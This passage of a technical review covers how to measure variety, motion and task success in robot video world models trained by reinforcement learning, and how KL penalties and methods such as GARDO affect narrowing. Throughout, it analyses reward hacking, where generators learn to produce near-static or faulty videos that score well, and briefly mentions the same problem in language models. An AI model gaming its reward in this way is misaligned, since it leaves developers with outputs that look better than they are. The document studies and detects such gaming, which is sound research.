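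*WorldArena* (2026), another benchmark for robot world models, compares whole sets of videos using features from the video network V-JEPA. It adds the average similarity within the generated set to the average similarity within the real set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If the generated videos become more alike, the first term rises. Similarity is the squared product of the features, so the result depends only on the average products of pairs of features. Two sets can match on those averages even if one forms a few separate clusters and the other varies smoothly. The comparison also pools different tasks, so it can miss a loss of variety within each task.

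### Motion is a separate measurement

Dynamic degree measures motion within single videos, not variety between them. To calculate it, *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive world models, samples eight frames per second and uses the program RAFT to estimate how far each pixel moves between consecutive frames. It then averages the largest 5% of these movements for each pair of frames. A video counts as dynamic if this average exceeds a threshold in at least a set number of pairs.

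Using the largest 5% of pixel movements suits robot videos because the arm may fill only a small part of the picture. If 5% of the pixels move by 12 pixels each and the rest stay still, m_i is 12, while the average over the whole frame is only 0.6. But an arm that waves above the can without touching it also passes the test.

A yes-or-no result hides any slowing down that stays above the threshold. *WorldArena* therefore uses a continuous score,

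S = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·(v/τ − 1)))

where v is the average of the largest 5% of movements and α sets how steeply the score rises. The threshold τ is 6/256 of the frame's shorter side, or about 11 pixels for a frame 480 pixels high, and a video exactly at the threshold scores 0.5. *WorldArena* also reduces a video's consistency scores if S is too low, so a still video cannot get full marks for staying consistent.

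Neither version measures what is moving or why. Fu and colleagues point out that deformation can raise dynamic degree, and the model with their highest value produced a visibly deformed basketball player. Drift of the whole picture can also raise it. In *SNF-Bench*, Minar, Oh and colleagues (2026) made the whole picture slide in fixed-camera videos of rivers, fire and other natural scenes. At the strongest setting, their measure of background displacement rose to 1.86 times its original value. Dynamic degree rose to 1.07 times its original value, so the damaged videos scored slightly better than the originals.

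Minar and colleagues measure the regions that should stay still separately from those that should move. They use optical flow early in the clip to find the moving regions, then estimate any shift, rotation or zoom of the whole scene from the still regions and subtract it. This would suit robot videos from a fixed camera, with the table as the still region and the gripper and can as the moving one, but it would not work without changes for a camera on the robot's wrist. They caution that a video that drifts from the beginning can distort the measurement, because the early frames define the regions.

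### DivGenBench and a version for robots

DivGenBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues for image generators, divides variety into four dimensions and has 800 prompts for each. The table compares the image generator FLUX before and after Flow-GRPO training on the reward model HPS-v2.1.

| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity divergence (lower is more varied) | Average similarity between the features of generated faces | 0.280 | 0.391 |
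| Artistic style coverage | Estimated share of a collection of real paintings that the generated styles reach, relative to other real paintings | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Spatial dispersion | One minus the average overlap of object positions between images from the same prompt | 0.563 | 0.389 |
| Photographic variance | Sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast | 0.408 | 0.168 |

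Variety fell in all four dimensions, but it can fall in only some of them. When Chen and colleagues used DanceGRPO with a text-match score added to the reward, faces became slightly more varied than in the original model (0.252), but style coverage still fell to 0.108, a loss that a single average would have partly hidden.

Only the spatial measure compares images from the same prompt. The prompts for the other three dimensions name different faces, painting styles or lighting, so a low score means that the generator no longer produces different pictures when the prompts call for them. *PAI-Bench* (2025) has a similar limitation in its diversity score for video models that follow control signals such as outlines or depth maps. It generates six videos from six different captions with one fixed random seed, so the score measures how strongly the video responds to the text, not how much repeated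 videos of one prompt differ.

Three of DivGenBench's dimensions concern appearance, which the first frame of a robot video already fixes. The spatial measure is the most useful starting point, but it would have to compare paths instead of positions in a still image. A robot version could use scenes with several known solutions, such as one where either arm could reach a can from above or from the side. It could measure variety in the choice of arm, direction of approach, grasp point and path of the object.

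Each scene would need two kinds of prompt. An open instruction, such as "lift the can", would show what the model does by default. Specific instructions, such as "lift the can from the left", would show what it can still do when asked. If the model always lifts from above when given the open instruction but follows the specific ones, its default behaviour has changed. If it lifts from above even when told to lift from the left, it may have lost the ability to lift from the left.

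### Comparing actions instead of pictures

A robot's behaviour consists of movements, so the most relevant measure would compare the movements directly. No published study appears to have done this for a world model before and after reinforcement learning, but the tools to do so exist.

*Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara et al., 2026) calculates a Vendi score for sets of successful robot demonstrations. It treats each demonstration as a path through a space of robot states, actions and image features, and compares the paths by their "signatures", which are series of integrals that describe a path's shape. The first integrals give the total movement in each direction, and later ones capture the order of the movements. For example, let x be the distance moved to the right and y the distance moved up. A gripper that moves one unit right and then one unit up has ∫x dy = 1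 and ∫y dx = 0. If it moves up first, the two values swap, although it ends in the same place. Speed has no effect on these integrals, so a faster version of the same movement does not count as a new behaviour.

In simulated tasks, policies succeeded more often when trained on sets of demonstrations with higher entropy (the logarithm of the Vendi score). The correlation between entropy and success ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. These correlations overstate the effect of variety, because the sets also differed in size, and both entropy and success tend to rise with more demonstrations.

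The same calculation could work on generated videos. A point tracker, such as CoTracker3, which Li and colleagues use to supply evidence for their reward, could follow the gripper and the can, or an inverse dynamics model could infer the robot's actions. A researcher would then discard the failed attempts and calculate a signature-based Vendi score for the remaining paths.

Both tools can fail on generated video. A tracker can lose a gripper behind an object, and an inverse dynamics model trained on real recordings may infer meaningless actions from an impossible movement. These errors would look like variety, but running the tools on several slightly altered copies of one video would show how much of the apparent variety they cause. Tracking the object as well as the gripper matters because identical arm movements can have different results.

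For a model that takes robot actions as input, the paths to compare are those from different commands.

### Making a fair comparison

Comparing a model's variety before and after training needs the same prompts, random seeds, guidance strength, sampler and number of denoising steps. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues used the same seeds for every image generator and made 40 images for each of 40 prompts. Fu and colleagues evaluated all their video models with 50 denoising steps and the same guidance strength.

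Guidance needs particular care because it can reduce variety without any further training. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) measures this loss in image generators by how much the logarithm of the Vendi score changes as guidance increases. In the Wan2.1 experiments of Kazimi and colleagues, the two entropy scores did not steadily rise or fall as guidance increased from 2 to 12, so no simple correction would make results at different guidance strengths comparable.

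The sampler matters because reinforcement learning adds noise at each denoising step, while the finished model may run without it. Comparing training rollouts from two samplers, as Li and colleagues did, can mix the effect of this noise with what the model has learned. Test videos should also start from different noise, even if each training group shared the same starting noise.

Researchers should calculate variety separately for each prompt and then average the results. If a model makes the same video every time it gets a given prompt, it has no variety within prompts, but pooling its outputs from 50 prompts can still give 50 different videos. Variety across prompts is worth reporting too, because a model can keep several ways of lifting a can while giving every scene the same lighting.

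Only successful videos should count towards the main result. In the earlier example of ten videos, training replaced five failures with more lifts from above and from the side. If the five failures all differ, the effective number of behaviours across all ten videos falls from 6.3 to 2.0, but among the successes alone it stays at 2.0. The check for success must not have been used in training.

This filtering leaves five successes from before training and ten from after. The Vendi score tends to rise with sample size, which favours the larger set. Drawing five of the ten at random many times and averaging the scores removes this bias.

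Detecting rare behaviours requires many samples. If a model generates a lift in 5% of its videos, it takes 59 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Confidence intervals should reflect the number of independent samples. Sixteen videos form 120 pairs, but many of those pairs share a video, so treating them as independent would make the interval far too narrow. A common way to estimate an interval is to resample the data many times and recalculate the result. Resampling whole prompts is best here, because resampling individual videos creates duplicates, which lower the measured variety.

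Motion scores also need confidence intervals. Before training, Choi and colleagues counted 39 moving videos out of 72, or 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 65%. Chance could easily explain a drop to 36 moving videos, but not the actual drop to 2.

| Measure | What it detects | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | Videos from one prompt becoming more alike | Counts timing, texture and deformation as variety |
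| Nearest-neighbour spread | Videos packing more tightly than real ones | Hardly registers the loss of a whole behaviour |
| Vendi score | A fall in the effective number of distinct videos | Depends on the similarity function and sample size |
| Coverage or recall | Real behaviours missing from the generated set | Needs several real solutions for each scene |
| Dynamic degree or optical flow | Loss of motion within videos | Cannot distinguish repeated motion from varied motion |
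| DivGenBench | Loss of variety in faces, styles, layouts and lighting | Made for images; the first frame of a robot video fixes most of these |
| Variety of actions or paths (proposed) | Loss of different ways to do a task | Errors in tracking or inferred actions look like variety |

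## How can one tell that plausibility or task success is falling while the reward rises?

Engineers can detect that success is falling while the reward rises by using a check for success that played no part in training. A fair measure of variety needs the same check, because it counts only successful videos. Engineers can also look for flaws in the scorer before training by testing it on deliberately bad videos.

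### Questions about the video

*PAI-Bench* has 5,636 yes-or-no questions for 1,044 prompts, each with an expected answer. One question might be whether the can is off the table at the end. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large vision-language model, answers the questions using two frames from each second of the generated video. The domain score is the percentage of its answers that match the expected ones.

For robot models, Li and colleagues use 174 tasks with 913 questions, so a difference of one point is about nine answers. The size of this subset is uncertain because *Cosmos 3* (2026), the report on a later model in NVIDIA's Cosmos family, lists 107 robotics prompts and gives 174 as the number for common sense. Its counts for the six domains add up to 1,033, but it gives the total as 1,044, so it contains at least one mistake. Robotics scores from different papers may therefore cover different tasks.

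Real robot recordings score 91.8, which is the practical ceiling. The judge gets about one question in twelve wrong even on real footage, because it misreads the frames or the question is unclear. The weakest of the 15 video models still scores 48.9, but some of those points may come from questions that the starting image already answers. An easy way to check is to score a clip that only repeats the starting image. Points above that baseline depend on what happens in the video.

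The judge can also miss brief faults. A typical Cosmos-Predict2.5 clip lasts just under six seconds, so the judge receives about 12 of its 93 frames. If a can passes through a finger for a quarter of a second, the fault may fall between two of the frames the judge receives.

*PAI-Bench* checked its domain score against human opinion by having people compare pairs of videos for physical plausibility. Across eight models and the real recordings, the score had a correlation of 0.857 with the human ratings. That is good evidence that the score separates strong models from weak ones, but small differences in it are less reliable. CogVideoX1.5 scored 3.2 points higher than HunyuanVideo-I2V, yet people found HunyuanVideo-I2V more plausible. Two checkpoints (saved versions of one model from different points in training) may differ by less than 3.2 points.

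A public benchmark is not necessarily held out. In the June version of their paper, Li and colleagues ran PAI-Bench with Qwen3.5 as the judge because their reward used the same model, so the benchmark misses the same errors as the reward. The same problem occurs in the work of Peng and colleagues.

### A benchmark that penalises stillness

Deng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World*, used RBench, a benchmark for robot videos, to test 25 models on 650 starting images with instructions. A multimodal language model inspects a grid of frames from each video. For plausibility, it looks for floating objects, parts that pass through each other, things that appear from nowhere and objects that follow the gripper without contact. For task adherence, it checks whether the robot carries out the required actions in the right order. For example, a robot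 that has to open a refrigerator, take out a box and close the door completes two of the three actions if it leaves the door open.

Deng and colleagues convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them:

task completion = (plausibility + adherence) / 2

visual quality = max(0, 0.8·stability + 0.2·smoothness − motion penalty − stability penalty)

Stability means that the robot and the objects keep their shape and identity. To compute the motion penalty, software tracks points on the robot and subtracts the movement of the background. The penalty starts when the result falls below 0.1, and it rises to 0.2 for a robot that does not move.

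This penalty is fairly mild. A frozen clip would get full marks for stability and smoothness, so its visual quality would be 0.8. If the judge saw nothing implausible but none of the required actions, task completion would be 0.5. The average of the two is 0.65, which is higher than the 0.607 scored by the best of the 25 models. The 0.65 is calculated from the formulas, and a real judge would probably give a frozen clip less for plausibility, because the judge's instructions also cover whether the whole sequence of actions makes sense. Still, anyone using RBench to look for reward overfitting should report task adherence separately.

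The motion measure keeps the robot's apparent motion in full when the background moves at least as much as the robot. A video in which the camera pans past a motionless arm could therefore avoid the penalty.

RBench's rankings correlate at 0.96 with human rankings, but across only ten models, which 30 people compared in pairs. The human scores for Hailuo v2 and Cosmos 2.5 were almost equal (0.513 and 0.500), while their RBench scores were much further apart (0.565 and 0.464). Deng and colleagues estimate that, after rescaling, a model's benchmark score will usually fall within about 0.11 of its human score, but the ten benchmark scores only range from 0.256 to 0.570. RBench can rank quite different models well, but this evidence doesn't show that it can reliably order two checkpoints 0.03 apart.

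### Scores that rise when less happens

The formulas behind *PAI-Bench*'s quality score show why a frozen clip gets almost perfect marks for consistency and smoothness. The subject consistency of a video of T frames is

S = [1 / (T − 1)]·Σ_{t=2}^{T} ½·(d_1·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t)

where d_t is a list of image features for frame t, scaled to length one. The formula compares each frame with the first frame and with the one before it. If all the frames are identical, every product is 1 and so is S. To measure smoothness, software removes every other frame, reconstructs the missing frames from their neighbours and compares them with the originals. It can reconstruct a frozen clip perfectly.

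Consistency scores can rise even when a video loses only some of its motion. In their work on video editing, Li, Gao and colleagues measured two kinds of consistency as they removed motion from the same clips. They measured the similarity of image features between frames, and warping error, which is the difference that remains after software shifts one frame to line up with the next.

| Version of the clip | Feature consistency (higher is better) | Warping error (lower is better) |
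|---|---|---|
| Original edit | 0.869 | 33.20 |
| Every second frame shown twice | 0.919 | 23.39 |
| Every fourth frame shown four times | 0.950 | 16.08 |
| First frame throughout | 1.000 | 0.03 |

Both measures improved at every step while the video got worse. In the second row, half of the adjacent frame pairs are identical, which raises the average even if the other pairs become slightly less alike.

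Generated videos can score higher than real recordings on these metrics. In *PAI-Bench*, HunyuanVideo-I2V did so for subject consistency (94.3 against 93.3), background consistency (95.3 against 94.2) and smoothness (99.5 against 99.1). Its quality score matched that of the real recordings at 78.0, but its domain score for robotics was only 68.9, against their 91.8. Too little movement would explain both the high scores and the low domain score. It would also fit with *RoboAlign-R1*, where the same model was the worst at following instructions, but *PAI-Bench* has no measure of motion to confirm it. Consistency that rises above the level of real footage is therefore a reason to check for missing motion.

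PAI-Bench's overall score is the unweighted average of its quality and domain scores, so a three-point gain in quality can hide an equal loss in the domain score.

### Prediction surprise

Another way to look for physical faults is to measure how predictable a video is. WMReward, from *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), uses V-JEPA 2, a network that predicts features of a video instead of its pixels. "Surprise" rises with the difference between the predicted and actual features, so a can that vanishes should score high. WMReward improved the results of general video generators on two physics benchmarks without further training. However, V-JEPA 2 captures only limited information about material properties such as weight and friction, so WMReward may miss a heavy can that moves as if it were empty.

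Low surprise can also mean that nothing happened. Li and colleagues give WMReward's values for seven example videos. In the two videos with the lowest values, 0.409 and 0.428, their scoring system found that the robot never picked up the cube or box it was supposed to move. Two successful sweeping videos scored about 0.465, and another failure had the highest value, 0.481. Seven videos of different tasks and lengths can't establish a pattern, but they show that surprise alone doesn't separate success from failure. Li and colleagues use surprise only as supporting evidence, never as a reward of its own.

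### Human comparison

*Cosmos 3* supplements three automatic benchmarks with two human evaluations. People can recognise a failed grasp that the benchmark questions don't cover, but their judgements depend on what they are asked. The DenseDPO annotators often preferred a clean, nearly static video, so asking which video is "better" could favour a checkpoint whose videos have become nearly static. It is safer to have raters first record whether the robot completed the task in each video and then choose the more plausible one. Both videos should come from the same prompt, and the raters should not know which checkpoint made which.

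Small human studies are noisy. Li, Gao and colleagues included control pairs in which neither video had been altered, and the first video still got 62% of the votes (95% confidence interval 48% to 74%). Estimating a preference to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 independent votes, and several votes on the same pair are not fully independent.

### Testing the scorer on edited clips

Engineers can look for a scorer's weaknesses before a generator exploits them. In their October revision, Li and colleagues assembled 80 clips for this purpose, including real robot videos they had edited. The table gives one example of each of four edits.

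| Edit | Instruction to the robot | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen first frame | Grasp a garment again and lift it | Repeats the first frame for the whole clip |
| Blurred outcome | Release the edge of a garment | Shrinks every frame from number 14 onward to 6 × 4 pixels and enlarges it again |
| Erased interaction | Place a block in a tray | Covers the area with the most motion with a patch from the first frame |
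| Removed frames | Push a freezer drawer shut | Cuts frames 24 to 55 and stretches the rest to the original length |

An edit does not always turn a success into a failure. A clip with missing frames may still show success if the drawer is clearly shut at the end, so each clip has a separate reference label. Of the 80 clips, 57 are failures, 3 show too little to judge, and 20 show partial or complete progress. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 60 failed or unjudgeable clips received a reward above zero.

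| Scorer | Clips with a positive reward, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 60 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 60 |
| A multimodal language model that scores the video directly | 50 or 57, depending on the model |
| Li and colleagues' reward agent, which gathers evidence in several steps | 0 or 3, depending on the model |

Because a scorer that always output zero would pass this part perfectly, they also counted zero rewards among the 20 clips that show progress.

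### Why the test flatters the agent

The difference between 60 and 0 exaggerates the agent's advantage, because the agent has a rule that sets some rewards to zero and the older scorers do not. VideoAlign's scores are continuous, so they are almost never exactly zero. The lowest score from UnifiedReward-Flex is 1 out of 5, so it can produce a zero only if someone shifts its scale.

In three of the agent's own examples, it judged the videos to be failures, and its scores before the final rules were applied were 0.08, 0.28 and 0.28. Without those rules, all three would have counted as errors in this test.

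Counting positive scores is also a poor guide to how well a reward will work in GRPO, which uses only the differences between videos in a group. A scorer that gave every failure 0.05 and every success 0.90 would make 60 errors out of 60 by that count, yet it would train a model well. A better test would measure how often a scorer ranks a successful video above a failed one for the same instruction, much as Li, Gao and colleagues compared altered edits with the originals.

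The high counts of nonzero rewards from direct scoring by a language model are harder to dismiss, because the model can output zero. But it may have given partial credit for a clear picture or a sensible approach to the object, so the size of the rewards matters as well as their number.

The reference labels were generated automatically. Li and colleagues also had an automatic judge decide whether each reward was reasonable, on these 80 clips and 100 ordinary ones. The judge was instructed to be lenient and reject only clear, important mistakes. It also read the scorer's explanation, and a persuasive one could make a wrong reward look reasonable. One of the scoring models came from the same family as the judge, so the two may miss the same mistakes.

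Li and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's developers had already seen the clips, which may make the results look better than they would on new ones. Even if the clips had been new, 60 would be too few to rule out occasional errors. No errors in 60 clips is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, and three errors with a rate of up to about 14%. The model generates 256 videos in a training round. If half of them fail, a 5% error rate means that about six failed videos are rewarded each round, and training will make videos like them more common.

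### An earlier check with human labels

The June version of the paper reports a different test of an earlier design. Li and colleagues used Kairos-3.0-Robot, an open robot world model, to generate a video for each of 100 instructions, then compared the agent's verdicts with human labels. The verdicts matched the labels on 91% of the videos overall. Agreement was 96% for visual quality, 90% for following the instruction, 87% for task completion and 82% for physical plausibility, so the agent was least reliable on the two qualities that reward overfitting is most likely to harm.

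This result can't validate the October agent, which collects evidence differently and uses other language models. The 82% agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how many videos were physically plausible. If 82 of the 100 were implausible, a scorer that rejected every video would also have reached 82%.

A reward that agrees with human ratings on ordinary videos may still be easy to exploit. In the video-editing study by Li, Gao and colleagues, the composite reward had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human quality ratings of normal edits, one of the best results among the scorers they tested. But it almost always gave the higher score to an altered clip with less motion. The researchers had to create the bad clips themselves to find this weakness.

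The test clips should include false movement as well as missing movement. Li, Gao and colleagues randomly shifted and rotated each frame, by up to 6 pixels and 2 degrees, to create meaningless motion. A scorer that only rewards differences between frames would give higher scores to these shaking clips. For robots, useful clips would also show an arm waving near a can, or a can rising before the gripper reaches it.

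### Following a training run

No set of prepared clips can cover everything a generator might learn to do, so the checks have to continue during training. At regular checkpoints, engineers can generate videos from a fixed set of new prompts and record the proxy reward, a held-out score for success and plausibility, the amount of motion, and the variety among successful videos. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the model is over-optimising. The motion and variety measurements help to identify what has gone wrong.

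Runs with a flat reward need the same checks, since Li and colleagues found undeserved scores even in runs whose reward hardly rose. Having people review the highest-scoring videos from each checkpoint helps, because GRPO reinforces these most strongly. If the share of failures among them grows, the model is learning to exploit the scorer. While developing the June version of their reward, Li and colleagues manually checked several hundred videos in each of more than 20 rounds.

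Best-of-n sampling provides a useful comparison because it uses the same reward without changing the model. The untrained model generates n videos for a prompt, and the scorer selects the one with the highest proxy reward. If the selected videos are worse than average on the held-out score, the scorer already ranks the untrained model's videos badly, and training will probably lower the held-out score further. If the selected videos are better than average but a trained model with the same proxy reward does worse, the problem arose during training, perhaps because the model began to make videos that the untrained one almost never produced.

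Comparing a trained model with best-of-n sampling is fairest when both have the same proxy reward. If the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 16 videos will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Reaching 2.9 standard deviations takes about 300 videos, so matching a heavily trained model soon requires too many videos to be practical.

The average success rate can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some tasks, so engineers should also check whether the trained model can still solve the tasks that the untrained model solved at least once in many tries. Suppose an untrained model succeeds 20% of the time on each of ten tasks. In 16 tries, it has a 97% chance of solving any given task at least once. If the trained model always succeeds on five of the tasks and never on the other five, the average success rate has risen from 20% to 50%, but the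 model can no longer solve half of the tasks.

More tries per task also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failures, there is a 56% chance that it will accept at least one of 16 failed videos. The untrained model fails more often, so it may appear to have solved tasks that it never did, and training will then appear to have destroyed an ability the model never had. A person should therefore confirm at least one success for each task before counting it as solved.

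### Two checkpoints compared

In this invented example, engineers train a robot world model on instructions for 100 tasks. They compare two checkpoints with the untrained model, using 16 videos per task from each. For each task, they also select the untrained model's video with the highest proxy reward.

| Measure (invented figures) | Untrained | Best of 16, untrained | Checkpoint 200 | Checkpoint 600 |
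|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Subject consistency | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Videos without a physical fault | 50% | 58% | 61% | 74% |
| The same, only where the gripper touches the object | 46% | 55% | 58% | 41% |
| Videos in which the task succeeds | 30% | 42% | 44% | 21% |
| Motion of gripper and object (untrained = 1) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Effective number of successful behaviours per task | 2.6 | – | 2.4 | 1.3 |
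| Tasks solved at least once in 16 tries | 88 | – | 90 | 47 |

Checkpoint 200 has improved, since its reward matches that of the best-of-16 videos and its success rate is slightly higher. Training has taught the model to generate directly the kind of video that the scorer would otherwise have to select from 16 samples. Motion and variety have fallen slightly, but the model still solves about as many tasks as before.

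Checkpoint 600 has overfitted its reward. It has the best results in the first three rows, with the highest reward, the steadiest picture and the fewest physical faults, but it succeeds less often than the untrained model, moves about a third as much and can no longer solve many of the tasks.

The two rows on physical faults show how a plausibility score can mislead. Checkpoint 600's videos have fewer faults overall than those from before training because the gripper never touches the object in most of them. In the videos where it does, faults are more common than before training. Any plausibility measure for robot videos should therefore include a separate score for videos with contact.

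The engineers would probably keep checkpoint 200 or look for a better one between 200 and 600. If they choose a checkpoint by its held-out score, that score will probably overstate its quality, just as the highest-scoring of many equally good policies looks better than it is. A final test on new tasks, scored by a judge or human raters who played no part in the choice, removes this bias.

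## Does keeping the model close to its starting point prevent the narrowing or cause it?

Most researchers who train generators by reinforcement learning try to prevent overfitting by keeping the model away from outputs that the scorer misjudges. They tie the model to a reference model with a KL penalty, keep the sampler noise low or stop training early. Li and colleagues argue that these precautions themselves narrow the model's behaviour, because training that samples only familiar videos never finds other good ways to do a task and keeps reinforcing the few the model already has.

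### How a KL penalty preserves variety

A toy experiment in *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows why the strength of the penalty is hard to choose. They trained a very small diffusion model to generate points in several clusters, then rewarded it for points in some of them. A large KL coefficient kept the model so close to its original distribution that the reward did not rise, while with a small one the model collapsed and missed most of the rewarded clusters.

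The same trade-off appeared when they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 in 2,000 steps, while diversity (the average feature distance between images from one prompt, times 100) fell from 21.8 to 15.9. With a penalty on every image, diversity stayed at 21.7, but the GenEval score reached only 0.81.

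*PRDP* (2024) reports a more extreme case. The prompts were the names of 45 animals, and the reward was an aesthetic score computed from the image alone. A generator trained without a KL penalty made similar images for every name, while one trained with a penalty still followed the prompts. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

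Evidence from video is weaker. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) penalised the squared difference between the velocities that the trained and original models predict at several denoising steps. The divergence stayed low and stable, but the penalty directly limits it, and it does not measure how varied the videos were. Motion fell in one run of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 despite a KL penalty.

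### Slower narrowing or less of it?

A KL penalty slows training, so a penalised model may be more varied simply because it has learned less. A fair comparison needs models with equal rewards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) made this comparison with image generators and found that runs with and without a penalty hacked the reward in similar ways once their rewards were comparable. On that evidence, a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping training early, but takes more compute.

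*iADD* (2026), also on images, compared diversity at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed diversity. Adding a KL penalty to its method reduced reward hacking but made overall performance worse.

He and colleagues report figures that suggest a partial benefit. They repeated their GenEval experiment with DiffusionNFT and used HPSv3 as a held-out evaluator.

| Training | Steps | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
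|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| KL penalty | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| KL penalty | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

The second and fourth rows have similar rewards, but quality collapsed without the penalty and stayed above its original level with it, so here the penalty did more than delay the damage. The penalty was much less effective at preserving variety, which still fell by more than a third.

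The last two rows also show the limits of early stopping. HPSv3 fell by about 1.5 points between steps 400 and 1,200, so stopping at step 400 would have kept some quality, but with a much lower GenEval score. It would not have preserved variety, because almost all of that loss had happened by then. In the video experiments of Su and colleagues, most of the loss of spread also came in the first 500 steps. An engineer who stops training when held-out quality starts to fall may therefore be too late to preserve variety.

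### The starting mix

A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on rewards from automatic checkers, shows that the penalty keeps exploits rare only if they were already rare in the reference model and the trained model stays close to it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that stronger penalties kept language models closer to the reference but reduced exploration. A method that suppressed only the updates for which the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak on the held-out reward.

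Anchoring can do harm if training would have improved the model's mix of outputs. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the checker accepted some wrong answers, but training without a strong KL penalty made those answers rarer. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 pulled the model back towards its original mix and reduced accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. A robot world model could have the same problem. If the can floats up to the gripper in half of the starting model's accepted lifts, and the scorer rates these the same as real lifts, a strong anchor would keep the proportion near half.

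Changing the reference changes the mix that the penalty preserves. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that tying an image generator too strongly to its original version without classifier-free guidance can pull it towards low-quality images. It therefore uses the original model with guidance as the reference. *When Anchors Shift the Target* (2026) calculates the effect of such a change. If π_g is the guided model and π_ref the unguided one, using π_g as the reference is equivalent to keeping π_ref and adding this reward for every output x:

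β·log(π_g(x)/π_ref(x))

Penalizing the model for moving away from a guided reference is equivalent to adding a reward for whatever guidance makes more common. Guidance often reduces variety, so this penalty could narrow the model even if the scorer gave every output the same score. The equivalence is exact when the penalty applies to finished outputs, but not for the usual penalty on velocities.

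The right strength for the KL penalty also varies between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), SDXL made good images with a KL coefficient of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Testing each value took a separate run of 32 GPU hours, and video models take more compute to train.

### Penalising only suspicious images

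GARDO keeps the KL penalty but applies it only where the reward looks untrustworthy. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward. It then subtracts the average share that the image beats on two other scorers, an aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, which scores human preference. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. At the start of training, only the 10% of images with the highest values receive the penalty. The algorithm adjusts this share later in training, but it stayed at around 10%.

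This check can't catch a flaw that all the scorers share. That is a serious weakness for video, because in Fu and colleagues' experiments, nearly still videos scored higher on HPSv3, VisionReward and VideoAlign's motion-quality score. If GARDO used these three scorers, it probably wouldn't penalise such videos.

GARDO also replaces its reference with a copy of the current model after 100 updates, or sooner if the KL loss exceeds 0.0001. The published algorithm copies the model outright, although the survey by Liu and colleagues describes this as a moving average. Replacing the reference lets the model keep improving, but removes the limit on how far the model can eventually move from its starting point, as in the example of the four lifts.

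Finally, GARDO multiplies every positive advantage by the distance between the image and its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3 features. This reinforces good images more when they differ from the others. Negative advantages stay the same, so bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual. In the toy experiment, with this bonus alone, the model found all the rewarded clusters, including one that the original model generated a tenth as often as the others.

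These are the GenEval results after 2,000 steps of GRPO. The versions in the table that were trained without GARDO did not divide rewards by their standard deviation.

| Training | GenEval (the reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
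| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the same reward as training without a penalty and preserved far more quality and variety. Without the bonus, however, it preserved less variety than an ordinary KL penalty, so its increase in variety over the original model depends on the bonus.

The increase in diversity may partly reflect how He and colleagues measured it. They used DINOv3 features for both the bonus and the diversity score, so the generator may have learned to produce differences that change those features but that people would not care about. The bonus also worked much less well with DiffusionNFT, where GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 but a diversity score of only 14.57, a third below the original model's.

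Robot videos from one prompt may be only about 0.02 apart in DINOv3 features. Unless these distances are rescaled, the bonus would multiply positive advantages by numbers that small and leave negative advantages unchanged, so training would almost entirely push the model away from bad videos. The GARDO paper leaves open whether the method can scale to video, given the computation its extra reward models require.

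### Is low noise the same as low variety?

A sampler close to the deterministic ODE doesn't necessarily produce a narrow set of behaviours, contrary to what Li and colleagues argue. Different starting noises still give different videos, and in theory the ODE and the SDE have the same overall range of outputs.

Low sampler noise makes the videos in a group more alike when they all begin from the same starting noise, as in the work of Xue and colleagues and in GARDO. *PRECISE* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generators, explains that too little sampler noise leaves the rewards in a group nearly equal, so the model improves slowly, while too much makes denoising unstable and the rewards less reliable.

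*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) introduced the method that Li and colleagues use as their cautious baseline. Coefficients-preserving sampling (CPS) corrects an error in earlier SDE samplers, which leave too much noise in the latent when they take few denoising steps. For example, in a step from noise level 0.5 to 0.4, Flow-GRPO's usual setting leaves about 0.415. The excess builds up into visible grain, and reward models score grainy images inaccurately.

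CPS first estimates the clean latent, x̂, and the noise, ε̂, from the current latent. It then moves from noise level t to s with

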